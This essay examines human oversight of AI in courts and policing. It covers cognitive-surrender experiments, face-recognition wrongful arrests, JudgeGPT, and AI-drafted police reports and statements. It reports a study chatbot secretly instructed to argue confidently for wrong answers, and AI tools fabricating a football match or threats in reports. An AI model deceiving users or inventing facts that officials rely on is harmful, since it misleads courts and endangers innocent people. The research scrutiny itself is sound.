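Generative AI answers in fluent sentences, often with a supporting argument. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting such an answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender", because the machine's judgment replaces the person's own. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over a task, as with a calculator, but keeps checking the result.

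Three experiments included 1,372 participants in all. Each participant tried to solve seven puzzles designed to suggest an appealing wrong answer. Many could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and to argue confidently for the appealing wrong answer to others.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. With it, they got 71% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Those who consulted it accepted its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although it was wrong about half the time. If a court asks a judge whether she felt in control, her answer may therefore be unreliable, because people may be most confident when they have done the least checking.

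The participants overrode 20% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7% of its right ones, so they did not follow it blindly. If people overrode a yes-or-no tool at those rates, they would improve accuracy only when the tool was right less than about 73% of the time. This comparison is rough because the puzzles had open answers, so rejecting a wrong answer did not guarantee finding the right one.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced participants' accuracy whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Those who used the chatbot a lot and received correct answers still did well. A hurried officer may therefore have good reason to rely on a tool, which makes it harder to persuade the officer to stop relying on it when it is wrong.

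*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, in a laboratory setting, wrong advice from AI made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. This matters because an examiner who can say "inconclusive" is an important safeguard against false matches. However, the experimenters chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so it is unclear how people would behave with a tool that is usually right.

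Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, applies the idea of cognitive surrender to the police. His main example is Angela Lipps, whom officers arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 after a face search linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. She had never been to North Dakota and could prove that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she stayed in jail until Christmas Eve. Review failed badly in this case, but the reason is uncertain because nobody measured what the officers were thinking, and it is unclear how much they checked. They may have surrendered their judgment to the tool, or they may simply have failed to investigate.

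Laboratory participants defer to chatbots, while real judges depart from risk scores in about a quarter of cases or more. One possible reason is that a judge has a professional opinion about bail before she sees a score, whereas a participant stuck on a puzzle may have none. Another is that a score is only a number, so the judge still has to do the reasoning. Because a drafted ruling includes the reasoning, the results on chatbots may be a better guide than those on risk scores to how judges will use drafting tools.

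### Lawyers and judges with AI assistants

In the most encouraging experiment, law students did the tedious work of checking the papers for default judgments. US courts grant millions of these judgments a year against people who never respond to a claim, and court staff should check that the papers are in order. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first examined 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, the defects were serious enough that the court should have refused. Staff attorneys there spend about four minutes on a case, so human review can be little more than a formality even without AI.

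The researchers then trained 66 law students and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the students worked alone. The others saw an assistant's recommendation on every legal requirement, with quotations from the file that they could open and check. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. On one requirement, the balance owed, they made 62% fewer errors.

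Accuracy would also have risen if the students had accepted a good tool's answers without checking them. Comparing the students with the assistant alone is the better test of their review. The students did better on six of the seven requirements, by between one and three percentage points, though these differences may be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues found that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

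The task was unusually well suited to review. Checking a quoted payment date is much quicker than searching 55 pages for it, and the date is either in the file or not. A witness's credibility cannot be checked in the same way. The experiment also took place outside the court, with no real defendant waiting for an answer.

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to one of three groups. The first received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. The specific training made judges use the tool about four times as much. Courts in districts with a typical share of these trained judges resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases a year.

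Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the judges' writing rose slightly. This is evidence that the extra speed did no obvious damage, but an appeal rate is a weak test of control because a party may not know that a program influenced the ruling, or may lack the money to appeal. The researchers did not plant wrong answers to see whether judges would notice them, so we cannot tell from the trial how often judges accepted a bad suggestion.

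According to heise online's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments*, two US federal judges withdrew rulings so flawed that the parties noticed at once. One of them, Judge Wingate, explained that an assistant had used a language model to write a first draft. In both cases, the judges missed the errors and the parties exposed them by contesting the rulings. Two cases don't show how common such failures are, and less obvious errors would be less likely to come to light.

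### Remedies that researchers have tested

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they overrode 42% of them, compared with 20% in the control group. They also overrode fewer of its right answers, 8% instead of 12%. In the simplified yes-or-no terms used above, the control group's overrides would improve accuracy only with tools that are right less than 62% of the time. With payment and feedback, that threshold rises to about 84%.

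It would be improper to pay judges for each accurate ruling, and instant feedback is rarely possible. An officer may learn within a day that a suspect has an alibi, but a magistrate who detains someone never learns whether he would have come to court. She therefore gets no feedback on one of her two possible errors, detaining someone unnecessarily.

Having reviewers decide before they see the output is easier to arrange. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other designs that force users to stop and think with 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a police force should not expect its officers to adopt such a step voluntarily. It could require an examiner to note the distinguishing features of the blurred face before seeing any candidate,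 which would also leave a record of her own opinion. The experiment was about choosing healthier meals, so it is still uncertain whether the step would help in a police station.

Mehmood and colleagues found that specific training led judges to use the assistant more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where answers take longer to check and are more likely to contain fabrications. Such training may be a more realistic remedy than urging judges to be vigilant, because it steers them away from outputs they would struggle to check.

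The students in Los Angeles could check the assistant's quotations, but Worledge and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant that lacked them, so they could not show how much of the gain came from the quotations. They included quotations because earlier research had found that free-form explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers, whereas evidence that lets users check an answer can reduce over-reliance. The finding about explanations is a reason to be cautious about displaying a tool's "reasoning" beside a face match.

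Planted errors are useful mainly for measuring how well reviewers perform. A police force could mix searches with known answers into its ordinary work and calculate *a* and *b* for its reviewers, as Shaw and Nave did in effect with their hidden instructions. It would have to intercept the planted matches before anyone made an arrest. The force would learn far more from the results than from an override count, and it could also compare reviewers who have ten minutes with reviewers who have an hour.

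### Does oversight legitimize bad tools?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers have relied on human review without asking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Because the policies assume otherwise, he argued, they make faulty tools seem acceptable. An agency can answer every complaint about errors or bias by saying that a human has the final word, and when something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame that human.

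A promise of human review can lead officials to adopt a flawed tool even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a police chief would reject a face recognition tool with many false matches if its results led directly to arrests, but buys it because an officer will check each match. If the officer catches few of the errors, people would have been safer with neither the review policy nor the tool. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court likewise accepted a secret scoring method partly because the sentencing judge kept the final decision.

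One reply is that Green's argument applies only to badly designed review. The law students caught most of their assistant's errors, some bail judges beat the algorithm, and trained facial examiners did much better than passport officers. If good design can produce such results, the reply goes, lawmakers should require it rather than give up on reviewers. The reply is right about the first part of Green's argument, which is too sweeping if it means that people can never review these tools well. Dane County also shows that removing the human can make decisions worse.

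It is less successful against the second part. Most of the policies Green criticised did not require evidence that review worked, and the favourable results come from conditions that many courts lack. The students had a checklist, quotations and ten minutes for each case. In 2025, Green again pointed to the pressure on reviewers, who are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through (quoted in Hindi, *Green*, 2025). A legislator who cites the students' results to defend review by a magistrate with forty bail files is doing what Green warned about.

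Green's proposal allows human review. An agency would have to justify using the tool at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and both would need public approval before the agency could adopt the tool. Someone who believes in well-designed review has little reason to object, because they would only have to prove their case in advance. The proposal also fits the tracing condition, since the officials who approved the tool would have to answer for the review they promised.

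The burden of proof should be heaviest where a reviewer has nothing independent to compare with the output, and Lasagni worries that judges are in this position. An officer can telephone a suspect's employer, and a clerk can open the page that a program has quoted, but a magistrate cannot check in advance whether a risk score's prediction will come true. Her review can only be as good as the facts she has about the defendant that the score does not include. If she has no such facts, or no time to read them, the court has no good reason to claim that she controls the decision.

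## Investigation: suspects, searches and arrests

Human control should be easier to achieve in an investigation than at a bail hearing, because a detective can usually check a name suggested by an AI tool before acting on it. Control depends on what the detective does to check it. A facial recognition match is a good enough reason to look someone up in police records or call their employer. It is a weak reason to search their home, and by itself it is no reason to arrest them.

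Ubertis exempts investigators from his five conditions. Whether a later trial can excuse looser control during an investigation is a separate question, but the wrongly arrested people described below lost between a few hours and five months of freedom before any trial could have helped them.

### From image to arrest

A face search starts with a picture of the unknown person, the probe image. The software finds the face in it, converts its features into a numerical template and compares this with the templates of the faces in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the faces with the highest scores form a candidate list, which can run to hundreds of people. Someone then compares the candidates with the probe image and picks one or none. If they pick one, an investigator should look for other evidence before anyone makes an arrest.

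The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida man, describes how these steps go wrong. Photographs in police databases mostly show people facing the camera in good light. The probe image, however, often comes from a surveillance camera and shows a face that is blurred, turned away or in shadow, and the template becomes less reliable as image quality falls.

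The score measures how similar two templates are. A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. That chance also depends on whether the culprit's photograph is in the database, which the software cannot determine. If it is not, every candidate is innocent, but a large database will probably still contain someone who closely resembles the culprit. The database that Florida's police forces share held over 38.5 million images in 2022. The person who compares the photographs has a hard job because the software has picked out the innocent people who look most like the culprit.

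### How many of the names are wrong?

The risk of pursuing an innocent person depends heavily on the database and the reviewer. In an invented example, a police force runs 1,000 searches, each of which returns one person or nobody. The culprit is in the database in 300 searches, and the software returns him in 270 of these and nobody in the other 30. In the remaining 700 searches, the culprit is not in the database, and the software returns an innocent person in 70. Of the 340 names returned, 70 (about 21%) are wrong.

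| Reviewer | Culprits kept | Innocent people kept | Share of names that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| Keeps every true match, rejects 20% of false ones | 270 | 56 | 17% |
| Keeps every true match, rejects 80% of false ones | 270 | 14 | 5% |

The weak reviewer barely improves on having no reviewer, although the force could truthfully say that a human checks every match. Even the good reviewer's results depend on how often the database contains the culprit. If it did in only 100 of the 1,000 searches and the software performed just as well, the software would return 90 culprits and 90 innocent people. About 17% of the names left after the good reviewer's check would still be wrong. A detective deciding how far to trust a match therefore needs some idea of how likely the culprit was to be in the database.

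The risk also differs between groups. Research for Britain's Home Office found false positive rates of 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*. Antena 3's *L-a confundat algoritmul* adds that these rates applied only in certain settings. At those rates, the software would return about 28 innocent people in the 700 searches where the culprit is missing if all the faces were Asian, and probably none if they were all white.

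### Robert Dillon

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. A facial recognition search by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office led the local police to a man named Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. A deputy arrested him at home the following August, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the incident, as Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports.

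The table follows the ACLU's account, which is one side's case in a lawsuit.

| Step | Who could have stopped the error | What they knew or could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Officer Cohill, who photographed the restaurant's screen with his phone, and Officer O'Connell, the lead investigator, who circulated the photographs | The face was in shadow and turned away, and O'Connell had the original footage |
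| Candidate list | Sergeant Walters of the sheriff's office | He could see the poor image, but reported "a 93% match" with no warning and no word about other candidates |
| Human comparison | O'Connell | Dillon told him by telephone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose |
| Corroboration | O'Connell | The restaurant's manager knew the man as a regular customer, and licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county |
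| Warrant | Judge Kite | The application included the 93% match and the manager's identification, but not Dillon's denial, the regular customer or the plate search |

Of the people in the table, O'Connell had the most information and the judge, the only one who did not work for the police, had the least. Unlike Officer Brandt, who never opened the note about Keller's alibi, O'Connell looked for evidence and then left out what did not fit. If the ACLU is right, his investigation responded to facts only when they pointed towards Dillon, so it fails the tracking condition even though he did a fair amount of checking.

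Responsibility is easier to trace, because both forces had rules against treating a match as an identification. Sheriff Waters, whose office ran the search, had also publicly said that he would probably throw out an officer who offered him a face match as probable cause, according to News From The States. Walters and O'Connell can hardly say that nobody told them. But the ACLU points out that O'Connell's force had no rules on judging image quality, on what counts as corroboration or on what to tell a judge, so the people who wrote its policy also bear some responsibility. In June 2026 it emerged that Waters's office had relied on another false match to arrest Jalil Richardson, from North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail.

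### Why a line-up adds so little

A photo line-up seemed to confirm the match. An officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, and she picked Dillon's and wrote that she was "100%" sure. The warrant application presented this as a second, independent identification.

The manager's identification of Dillon was not independent of the software's match, because the software had picked Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the video. The police then chose the other five photographs for their resemblance to Dillon, so he was probably the closest of the six to the man the manager remembered. The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the lookalike from a set of photographs.

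Suppose the police put all 340 people from the invented searches in line-ups, and witnesses pick out 80% of the real culprits, or 216 people. If the innocent suspects bore no special resemblance to the culprit, witnesses might pick 10% of them, or 7 people, and only 3% of the identified suspects would be innocent. But if witnesses pick 60% of the lookalikes, they identify 42 innocent people, about 16% of everyone identified. The line-ups would then have reduced the share of innocent people only slightly, from 21% to 16%, though the police would probably feel much more certain.

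Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the suspect's appearance. In Dillon's case, such sources included the plate readers and the culprit's food order, which he had apparently placed by phone through an account with his contact or payment details. The ACLU believes the police never asked for it.

### What judges were not told

The latest ruling on a false match comes from Kentucky, and that case had even fewer steps. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a bad cheque at a bank in Florence, and the cameras filmed his face clearly. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still through a face search, which linked it to a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. Both Osorio and the man on film were Black and had facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and skin tones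 were different. Kilmer swore that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools" and that the two men matched.

On that basis a court issued a warrant. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May because he could prove that he had been working in Nebraska. The court could have stopped the error, but Kilmer had not told it that the identification came from software. Kilmer had the footage, the photograph and his department's policy that a match does not establish probable cause without further investigation.

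Osorio sued him, and on 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the case go ahead. He held that the Constitution does not allow a detective to delegate the assessment of probable cause to AI. Kilmer argued that no earlier court had ruled this, but Meredith thought no earlier ruling was needed. He gave the example of a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by on a street and then applies for a warrant based on his "investigative tools". Meredith accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but did not accept that this excuses trusting it without question. He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had explained how he identified Osorio, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer may still win, because at this stage Meredith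 had to take Osorio's version of events as true.

The ruling comes close to the tracking condition because it depends on whether the detective exercised any judgment of his own. But police may be able to get around it with a little corroboration. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match and a photo line-up, and she spent ten hours in jail. In 2025 a federal judge called this troubling but dismissed her lawsuit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that the officer had not been immediately aware of any evidence that would have cleared her. The judge's reasoning gives officers little incentive to look for such evidence. Detroit has since forbidden arrests based only on a match and a line-up.

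A judge deciding whether to issue a search warrant needs to know how the police identified the suspect, even when they may have the right man. In Cleveland, a face search in a murder case returned several people, including a man named Tolbert. ACLU of Ohio says that the police hid the search from the judge when they applied for a warrant for his home, where they then found evidence. The trial judge excluded that evidence. An appeals court told him to reconsider because he had not properly stated his reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scrutinize Facial Recognition Tech in Warrant, Ohio Court Orders*. The dispute was back on appeal in April 2026, when the defence lawyers' association NACDL (2026) filed a brief. The judge who issued the warrant could not weigh the match against the other candidates, so the decision to search Tolbert's home would have been the same if he had been the weakest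 match.

### Officers who did look

In January 2026, two officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his door in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, which is more than 100 miles away and which he had never visited. He offered proof that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but spent about ten hours in a cell. Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that when detectives from Thames Valley Police finally showed him the picture of the suspect, he asked whether it looked anything like him, and they laughed.

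Officers had compared the images before the arrest, so somebody at Thames Valley looked at a clean-shaven man who seemed to be about 18 and a bearded man of 26, and accepted the match. The arresting officers, who came from a different force, could have compared Choudhury's face with the suspect's if they had the picture with them. The detectives who laughed were probably no better at comparing faces than the colleague who approved the match, but they had Choudhury in front of them and had heard his denial. The colleague had started from the software's suggestion, which is known to make people more likely to see a match.

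In its letter to Choudhury, the force conceded that bias in the software might have caused the arrest, but denied racial profiling because officers had made their own assessment. The force thus used the human check to defend the arrest, but neither explanation identifies a person who will answer for approving the match.

Choudhury was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him before, in 2021. Now they have a second photograph of him. Only people whose pictures are in a database can be falsely matched, so a mistaken arrest can make another more likely unless somebody deletes the picture.

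In Reno, Nevada, an officer doubted a face recognition match but made the arrest anyway. In 2023 a casino's system flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. Officer Richard Jager telephoned his sergeant about the contradiction, and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger and check his identity with fingerprints. Jager suggested that Killinger might have an accomplice in the licensing office. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, he later testified that the arrest needed corroboration and had none. Both men had assumed that the match was correct and that the licence needed explaining. Asking them beforehand what would convince them that the software was wrong might have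 helped more than telling them to be careful.

### The rules in Kentucky and England

Kentucky and England have much the same written rule on face searches. Under a template policy for police departments from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a face search does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. In England, the National Police Chiefs' Council says that matches should guide an investigation and are not evidence.

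The main difference is who else can stop a mistake. In Osorio's case, Kilmer had to persuade a court before anyone could make the arrest, and the court could have refused if he had been frank. English police can arrest without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion and the arrest is necessary, so often nobody outside the force looks at the match first. England also has no statute specifically on face recognition, though the government opened a consultation on one in December 2025. The police run more than 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs.

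Some investigators do not know the English rule. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the search of stored images). According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the inspectors also found that some investigators made too few further enquiries, some users uploaded blurred images, and the police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

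The clear rule in Kilmer's department did not protect Osorio, but it mattered afterwards because Judge Meredith held that it had put Kilmer on notice. A written rule may therefore do more for tracing than for tracking. Fargo, whose police had Angela Lipps arrested, shows what happens without one. The city had no written policy on face recognition and no training of its own. It has told the court that other agencies ran the search and that any fault lies with Lipps or with parties outside its control, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. It also denies that its detective relied on the match alone. The neighbouring West Fargo force, which ran the search, did have a policy against relying exclusively on a match, as Lipps's lawyers point out in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

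### The AI Act's rules on faces

The EU regulates live face recognition much more strictly than searches of stored images. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* explains that the AI Act bans the police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time, with limited exceptions. The police may do so only to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

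National law must permit such use, and the police must first assess its impact on fundamental rights and register the system. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use, though in an urgent case the police can start without authorisation and request it within 24 hours. No decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person may be based solely on the system's output.

A search with a still from a till camera falls under Article 26 instead. The police need authorisation within 48 hours to search for a particular suspect, but not to make an initial identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The search that produced Keller's name would therefore need no outside approval. Article 26 repeats the bar on adverse decisions based solely on the system's output.

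As in the Law Enforcement Directive, much depends on the word "solely". The bar would cover Osorio's arrest as he describes it. It might not cover Dillon's, because the police also had a line-up, or Choudhury's, because Thames Valley could argue that its officers' comparison counts as additional evidence. Unless the courts require additional evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, the bar will not cover either of those two arrests.

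Article 14 adds that nobody may act on a biometric identification until two competent people have separately verified it. In the invented searches, fewer than 3 of the 70 innocent people would remain if each reviewer independently rejected 80% of the false matches. If the second reviewer simply accepted the first's decisions, 14 would remain. The real number would probably fall somewhere in between, because the same lookalikes would tend to fool both reviewers. But EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement where it considers two reviewers disproportionate. An exemption may be sensible when officers only want a list of people to look into, but it is hard to defend when the next step is an arrest.

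The limits on live use already apply, unlike Article 14 and the rules on stored images, which are among the postponed high-risk duties.

### What the tool leaves out

A reviewer can reject a false match, but she cannot notice when the software fails to return the culprit. In the invented searches, the software missed the culprit 30 times, and each time the detective saw either no candidate or a plausible stranger. The person who passes on the results can also leave out candidates. By the ACLU's account, Walters sent O'Connell one name and one score, so O'Connell could not see whether other candidates had scored nearly as high.

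The problem is greater when software sorts the contents of a seized phone. Suppose Keller's phone holds 60,000 messages, the tool marks 500 as relevant to the robbery, and a detective reads all 500 carefully. Keller's message telling his sister that he has just started his shift at the bakery is among the other 59,500, so however good the detective is, she never sees it. If a drafting tool then summarises the 500 messages for the prosecutor, the summary will omit it too.

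She could read a random sample of the messages the tool discarded. If she reads 500 and finds nothing relevant, she can be about 95% sure that no more than 0.6% of the discarded messages are relevant. But 0.6% of 59,500 is still more than 350 messages. Sampling will expose a tool that misses a great deal, but it will probably not find the one message that supports an alibi. It would be more useful to ask Keller where he was that evening and search everything on the phone from that time, or to let his lawyer choose some of the search terms. Somebody should also set the tool to look for signs of innocence, as the EU's highest court required of the software that screens airline passengers.

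The EU's AI Act leaves crime analytics software off its high-risk list, so *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* concludes that mainly voluntary standards will govern such software.

Tools that predict where crime will happen leave out crimes the police never recorded. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a month, but residents report 80 in the first and 40 in the second, perhaps because fewer people in the second are insured or trust the police. A tool that learns from the reports will send two-thirds of the patrols to the first district. Those patrols will come across further offences there and record them, which will skew the next prediction further towards that district. An officer can ignore the tool's map on a given night, but it doesn't show her the 60 unreported burglaries in the second district. The people who chose the tool's data could correct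 it, for example by comparing the police records with a survey of victims, and tracing should lead to them.

The AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality applies to predictions about individuals, so it doesn't cover a forecast about a street. When a tool ranks people instead of places, a detective who visits someone near the top of the list may find that he is harmless. A violent man with no police record may be near the bottom, so nobody has a reason to check on him. The force will learn of that mistake only if he hurts someone and an officer then checks how the tool had ranked him.

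## The case file: AI-drafted statements and disclosure

Prosecutors and judges learn about an investigation from the case file, which contains officers' reports, witness statements, summaries and lists of what else the police collected. AI tools now write some of these documents and select which of the others anyone reads. Reviewers can check a face match by comparing two photographs, but a wrong sentence in a police report is harder to spot because it looks like the rest of the text.

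### A report the officer did not write

The best-known drafting tool is Draft One, which the body camera company Axon launched in April 2024. SmarterArticles' *AI Writes the Police Report* (2026) describes how it works. In a few minutes, the software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person report. The officer fills in bracketed blanks, deletes what is wrong and signs the report as true. The signed report can then supply the probable cause for an arrest, and a jury may hear it.

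An officer who writes her own report records what she remembers. Her memory may be incomplete or self-serving, but it is her evidence. If she starts from an AI draft, she reads a finished account before she has put together her own, and the draft may fill gaps in her memory or replace parts of it. When she rereads the report a year later to prepare for trial, she may no longer know which details she remembered and which she accepted from the draft.

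The transcript also contains only what the microphone picked up. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) gives the example of a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband and one who reached "into" it. The first movement is ambiguous, while the second suggests that he was going for a gun, which can justify a search, a charge or a shooting. Unless somebody described the movement aloud, the officer has to rely on the video or her memory to determine which word is right. If the draft already contains one of the words, she may not notice that it needs checking.

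In January 2026 the press reported that a Disney film playing in the background had led Draft One to write that an officer in Heber City, Utah, had turned into a frog. Nobody would sign a report with such an obvious error, but *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a more dangerous one from an Australian test. The draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who checked the recording, she had said that there were no threats.

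Suppose Officer Brandt's camera recorded Keller saying "I wasn't at the petrol station" over the noise of traffic, but the AI draft reports him as saying that he was. Brandt has eight more reports to finish, so she skims the draft and signs it. A human was in the loop, but she would have signed either version, so the tracking condition is not met. The tracing condition is met if she knew that such drafts contain mistakes and that she would have to answer for them. The case file now contains something close to a confession from Keller, and his lawyer will discover the mistake only by playing the recording.

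Brandt may have been more careful when the tool was new. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports a warning from Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the police chiefs of Massachusetts, that an officer may check the first few drafts against the recording and then, after dozens of good ones, stop reading closely. The defence can later use this against the officer. In Chicago, the federal judge Sara Ellis questioned the credibility of immigration agents after learning that at least one had used ChatGPT for a use-of-force report, though the case set no binding rule on AI reports.

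Drafting tools may not save time. Axon's customer surveys suggest that Draft One has saved about 300,000 hours over some 600,000 reports, or half an hour each. Fradella and White report that studies have found no time saved, and that errors can get through even when officers review the drafts. Any saving depends on how carefully the officer checks. An officer who replays the whole recording of a forty-minute incident spends ten minutes more than the half hour saved. The computer scientist Simon Thorne accepts this extra time. He argues in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that someone who reads a draft and finds it reasonable does not provide the same safeguard as someone who compares it with the evidence.

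### Copilot in England and Wales

In England and Wales, most problems so far have come from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, a council body, about a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the group decided that the visiting fans should get no tickets. After public criticism, its chair asked the police for a written report so that the group could reconsider. The report, dated 24 October, said that Maccabi had last played in Britain in November 2023, against West Ham, but no such match took place.

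The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told police inspectors and members of Parliament that his force had not used AI for the report. But another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a Copilot search, according to the chief inspector's letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). Guildford then admitted the Copilot search in a letter to MPs, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports, and announced his retirement in January 2026. The force suspended its use of Copilot and referred the matter to the police watchdog, according to The Jewish Chronicle.

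Copilot played a limited part in this. The police did not mention the invented match in the briefing on 16 October, and it is one of eight inaccuracies Cooke lists from the written report. He attributes none of the others to AI. For example, the report said that Maccabi fans in Amsterdam had thrown innocent people into the river. The Dutch police knew of one person who ended up in a canal, and he was a Maccabi supporter.

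Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced what the force told the group. Officers were probably less inclined to look up the invented match because it fitted what they already believed. Some of the material had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking the fixture, though anyone could have done it in a minute.

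In *R v Gibson* (September 2026), the Court of Appeal dealt with a deliberate misuse of Copilot. The defendant had received 44 months for offences that included inflicting serious injury and threatening someone with a blade. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, explain how an officer prepared the victim personal statement, in which a victim tells the court how the crime affected her. The officer uploaded the victim's interview and asked Copilot for the most impactful statement possible. In the prompt, the officer quoted the sentencing guideline, asked for text that would meet its higher-harm category and gave the goal as "the highest sentence".

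The court called this "deplorable" and said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Gibson's sentence stood because the sentencing judge had recognised the rhetoric and relied only on facts the victim had actually given: the attacker wore a balaclava, and she feared he would kill her.

The officer in *Gibson* controlled the tool, and it did what the prompt asked. But the statement reflected the officer's wish for the defendant to get a long sentence, when it should have reflected what the victim had to say. More accurate software would not have changed that. Dolan and Hill point out that officers may write up a witness's account. The account must be the witness's own uninfluenced evidence, and the witness must read it, or hear it read, before signing.

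In a similar case, Derbyshire Police announced in June 2026 a criminal investigation into one of their detectives for perverting the course of justice. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns the alleged use of AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". Irish Legal News' *England* cites unnamed sources who allege that he prompted a chatbot to maximise the impact of victims' statements and to write summaries that would persuade prosecutors to charge. The authorities are reviewing a number of rape convictions. As of August, he had not been charged.

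The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is separately investigating a second Derbyshire detective for gross misconduct. The IOPC (2026) says the officer allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions. According to HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία*, which cites the *Financial Times*, the allegation concerns decision logs, in which investigators record why they took each step and which defence lawyers may be able to examine. If the allegation is true, some of those logs may give plausible reasons that the detective never had, which could mislead a court that later used them to trace a decision.

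### The pause

Also in June 2026, Alex Murray, head of the national centre PoliceAI, said he had told some forces to stop using AI to turn interview records into statements because he was not sure it was accurate enough. Rzeczpospolita's *Brytyjski wymiar sprawiedliwości zmaga się z nowym problemem. Chodzi o AI* adds that he seemed to have similar doubts about lists of evidence for the defence, though he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* says he had intervened only in some cases, although some headlines suggested a national ban. Murray also said every force has a policy telling officers to check everything Copilot produces.

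Such policies can be hard to follow. Derbyshire allowed its officers to use Copilot to draft reports and summarise information, as long as they entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. A detective would probably struggle to draft a report on a real case under that condition. In October the IOPC (2026) warned police chiefs that officers could commit misconduct without knowing it if the rules were unclear or out of date.

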